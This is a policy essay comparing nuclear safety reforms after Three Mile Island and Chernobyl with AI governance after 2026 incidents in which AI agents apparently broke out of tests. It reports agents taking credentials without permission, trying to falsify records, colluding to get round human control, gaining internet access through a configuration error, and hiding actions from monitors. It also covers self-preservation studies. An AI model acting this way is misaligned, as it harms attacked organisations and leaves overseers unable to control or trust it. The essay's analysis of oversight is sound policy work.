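Two weeks after Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony. In its October 1979 report, the Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators had made the accident worse, but traced their mistakes to poor training, confusing control rooms, and a belief among companies and regulators that reactors were already safe enough.

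The commission also found that almost the same thing had happened in September 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread the situation much as the Three Mile Island crew did 18 months later. An engineer at the company that built both reactors asked for new instructions, but they hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. Very little changed after the near miss, and the larger changes came only after the accident.

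| Reform | Date | What it required | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New NRC rules | From 1979 | Better training and control rooms, emergency plans for about 10 miles around each plant | American operators, by law |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | December 1979 | Regular inspections by experts from the industry | American operators, by agreement |
| Convention on Early Notification | Adopted September 1986, in force October 1986 | Prompt warning to the IAEA and to countries that radiation might reach | States that joined |
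| Convention on Assistance | Adopted September 1986, in force February 1987 | Procedures for requesting and giving help, with no duty to give it | States that joined |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | May 1989 | Sharing of experience, and visits by operators from other countries | Operators worldwide, by agreement |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Adopted June 1994, in force October 1996 | A regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power, and regular reports for other members to review | States that joined |

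The American reforms did nothing to prevent the Soviet accident seven years later. The NRC had no authority in Ukraine, and INPO inspected only its members' plants. The accident at Three Mile Island could not have revealed the problem with the RBMK's control rods, but it showed that operators need to hear about near misses at other plants. That lesson applied to the 1975 accident at Leningrad. A country may learn from its own warning shot while others carry on as before. This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power, because distance offers little protection against an attack over the internet.

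Governments agreed on the first two conventions five months after Chernobyl. They could move fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985, which negotiators could turn into treaties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years, and it still has no inspectors or penalties. The disaster made governments willing to act, but how quickly they acted depended on how much of the work was already done.

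### Pauses and outside evaluators

The 2026 break-ins were closer to Davis-Besse than to Chernobyl in the harm they did, but they have already changed how AI companies work. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking skill. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

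OpenAI also now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers an alert about a serious security breach if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

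The new measures soon failed. In September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI now intends to train its most advanced models without any internet access until it has better safeguards.

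OpenAI also said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (quoted in full in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). But METR and Redwood Research, which had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its public products. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

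Outsiders may soon be able to check AI companies more closely. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. In the pilot review, METR and Redwood found problems that OpenAI had missed, which shows why this access is useful. But each company decides for itself when to pause, when it is safe to resume, and how much an evaluator may see. None of these promises applies to a competitor that would rather not pause.

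### Promises and laws

By early December 2026, the incidents had produced many government initiatives but no new federal law on AI safety in the United States.

| Response | Binding on AI companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | No | First target dates at the end of December |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, announced 25 September | No, an arrangement between governments | Announced alongside a wider dialogue on AI |
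| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Companies must supply evidence if the FTC compels it | Under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would be | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Would be | Introduced, with disputed wording on state laws |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | In force since January, signed before the incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

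Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members make sure problems are fixed. The accord specifically mentions preventing models from hacking. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits.

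The accord became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when officials and the signatories met and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that they also "will aim" for the board committees to meet by the January date.

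Under the accord, as with INPO, an industry inspects itself. But INPO sends its own experts to every member's plant, and insurers have taken its findings into account. More importantly, operators who ignored INPO still had to answer to the NRC, which could close a plant. The accord has no regulator behind it, so if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model and the board committee does nothing, no one outside the company can order the company to stop.

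A federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might recommend something stronger. It has 120 days from early October to report on the government's role, and it has asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In the meantime, the FTC has more power over companies. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel testimony from executives in its investigation into unfair or deceptive practices. But the FTC can only apply existing laws, which were not written for escaped agents.

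Most of the binding rules on loss of control predate the incidents, which is the clearest evidence against the claim that only a disaster brings regulation. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that California's law included loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required developers to assess and reduce the risk. But the California law counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured, so the theft of data from Hugging Face would not qualify as one.

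### The new Congress

Voters have also put pressure on politicians without waiting for a catastrophe. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Because data centres raise electricity bills and take up land, the exit poll doesn't show how many of those voters were worried about AI escaping control.

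Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in direct response to the Hugging Face attack, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The bill would require large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

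As written, however, the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems offered to customers, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a test, and most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closer to covering such an incident. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a company's internal use of a model in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk", and would require independent audits.

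The original version of that bill would also stop states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection, and Lieu wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on the role of state laws or on which of the main proposals could become law. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

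Almost five months after one company's agents attacked another company, the federal government had obtained only promises, although most of the public wanted action. A supporter of the executive's view could fairly cite this as proof. But five months is a short time for Congress, and the Kemeny Commission alone took more than six to write its report.

### The trouble with waiting

Relying on a warning shot means assuming that a recoverable disaster will come before an unrecoverable one. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that it probably would. Its experts gave a 62 percent chance of the smaller kind of disaster by 2050 and, even with rapid progress, a 5 percent chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. If the two kinds strike at random, each at a steady rate, the smaller would come first about 19 times in 20.

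Governments would learn little about loss of control from most of those smaller disasters, because ordinary errors or criminals would cause them. If only one in ten were relevant, a useful warning would come before the worst outcome less than two-thirds of the time. That estimate is also optimistic because it assumes a steady rate of disasters. A system able to do irreversible harm might avoid a small, visible attack that would get it shut down. A model that learns to behave well only when someone is checking would be especially unlikely to provide a warning.

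A first disaster could also be too big to recover from, or leave a danger behind after the immediate damage is repaired. If copies of a capable model were spreading on other people's machines, a new law would bind its developer but would not remove the copies. The same is true of models that companies have already published.

Governments might also misunderstand what happened and learn the wrong lesson. Official experts at first mostly blamed Chernobyl on its operators, and took six years to shift more of the blame to the reactor. An attack by AI agents that nobody had directed might look like the work of a foreign state or a criminal gang. The obvious response would then be to arrest people or restrict who can use a model, even though the fault lay in how a company had trained it.

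People can also mistake a human attack for the work of rogue AI, as already happened with the South Korean banks. The security firm CrowdStrike described a human hacker who used AI tools, but Digital Trends wrote that "rogue AI agents reportedly hit two banks". A legislator who relied on that account might demand an off switch, which would do little against a thief with a downloaded model. Investigators need the agents' records to learn anything from an incident, but a company under suspicion has a reason to release as few of them as it can.

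Laws passed in a panic might also give too much power to whoever is in office. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a president who can shut down a model for safety reasons might use that power against a company whose chatbot he dislikes. It recommends a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. As an example, it cites a draft by Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

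A clear threshold would make abuse harder, but if officials had needed to wait for $1 billion in actual damage, they would have had to let the Hugging Face attack run its course. If they may act on a *risk* of such damage, somebody has to estimate the risk, which brings back much of the discretion that worries Cato. Having a judge review an order within days of its taking effect seems a reasonable compromise, since an attack may double in size overnight. Such rules are much easier to settle before an emergency.

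### Planning for the day after

The AI companies have reached a similar conclusion about timing, though for their own purposes. The timetable that insiders gave Axios for its 9 October report puts the major event they expect between April and October 2027. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints the report, says the companies are racing to educate members of Congress. Their planners assume that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster, and that legislators could lack the expertise they need. They also worry that slowing data-centre construction could hurt an already fragile economy.

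One Democratic aide told Axios that parties can cooperate in a real crisis, citing the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. In both, Congress passed very large emergency laws within weeks. Those laws mostly provided money, which a government can spend through existing institutions. Inspecting AI models takes specialists, access to data centres and agreed tests, which Congress can't arrange in a few weeks.

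If the companies are the only ones with draft laws ready, they will heavily influence what passes. That isn't necessarily bad, since they know the technology best and Anthropic's draft at least offers a definition to argue about. But a company benefits from rules that it can already meet and a smaller rival can't. The IAEA's guidelines were useful in 1986 partly because they came from a body that didn't run any reactors.

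### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a way to notice danger before a disaster. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect if a threat were growing, then record each time one appears. The seven signs for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that suited only its training, and a gradual loss of good behaviour after release. The warning level depends on how often and where these signs appear.

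| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

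The July attack is hard to place on the scale, which came out in February 2026. OpenAI's agents took login details without permission, tried to falsify records and worked together to get round human control. That is at least three signs in one case, which suggests Level 4. But the agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1. The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap because it also treats testing as a protected space, and the July attack showed that it may not be. Judging an incident by where the harm occurs would solve the problem in both cases.

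IST's evidence also includes laboratory studies of shutdown and self-preservation, the kind that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. People would soon stop paying attention to a scale that rose with every contrived experiment. Levels 3 and above are more useful, because they depend on incidents in real use.

A warning level is useful only if people have agreed what to do when it rises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend their warning level to help engineers and executives agree on responses in advance, and promise concrete measures in later publications. INPO and the NRC could make nuclear operators act on a near miss, but nobody has that role for AI. A simple start would be a duty to warn others, modelled on the 1986 convention. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but after its own review and on its own schedule.

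### Preparing for a failure nobody can rule out

Stix and colleagues, who proposed limiting what AI systems are allowed to do, think these preparations will be needed permanently. They expect companies and governments to give AI more access to important systems because doing so saves money or provides a military advantage. Society would eventually reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough skill, access and authority that misalignment or a malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Nobody can rule out a malfunction, even in a model with exactly the right goals.

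This part of their argument is persuasive because it does not depend on whether machines want power. They also think society is very likely to face such a threat at some point. That conclusion assumes that AI keeps improving and that people keep trusting it with more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that hospitals and power companies adopt new technology cautiously.

Their recommendations are practical in either case. Before putting a system into service, an operator should work out how it could cause harm in that setting, test it against those possibilities, and give it only the permissions its task requires. People and other AI systems should monitor it while it runs. Governments should have emergency plans that are easy to carry out. For a water company, that might mean a list of every agent that can reach its pumps, a way to disconnect them all, and staff who have practised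 running the plant by hand.

Practice would probably reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan. IST ran two exercises on a loss of control and found a large gap in how well the participants understood its consequences. Exercises cost little compared with a disaster, and they also help against criminals and faulty updates. Hospitals that had rehearsed working on paper would have coped better with the CrowdStrike outage, whatever its cause.

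### Why an off switch is not enough

A kill switch for advanced AI has support from both major American parties and some companies, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems at once. No company can remotely turn off the downloaded models that people run on their own equipment, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't cover most of these. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and it covers a company that offers one to customers only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A small open model like the one in Palisade's chain of copies would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

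A switch for each large company's own systems is much more feasible and worth having. But OpenAI could already stop its agents in July and didn't know it needed to, so better monitoring would have helped more than a better switch.

A model will become harder to turn off as it becomes more useful. If banks, hospitals and power companies all depended on the same model, an emergency order to stop it could cause the kind of blackout the order was meant to prevent. Officials would hesitate, perhaps for too long. The law could require those customers to keep a second system or a manual procedure, and to test this backup by switching the model off for a few hours each year.
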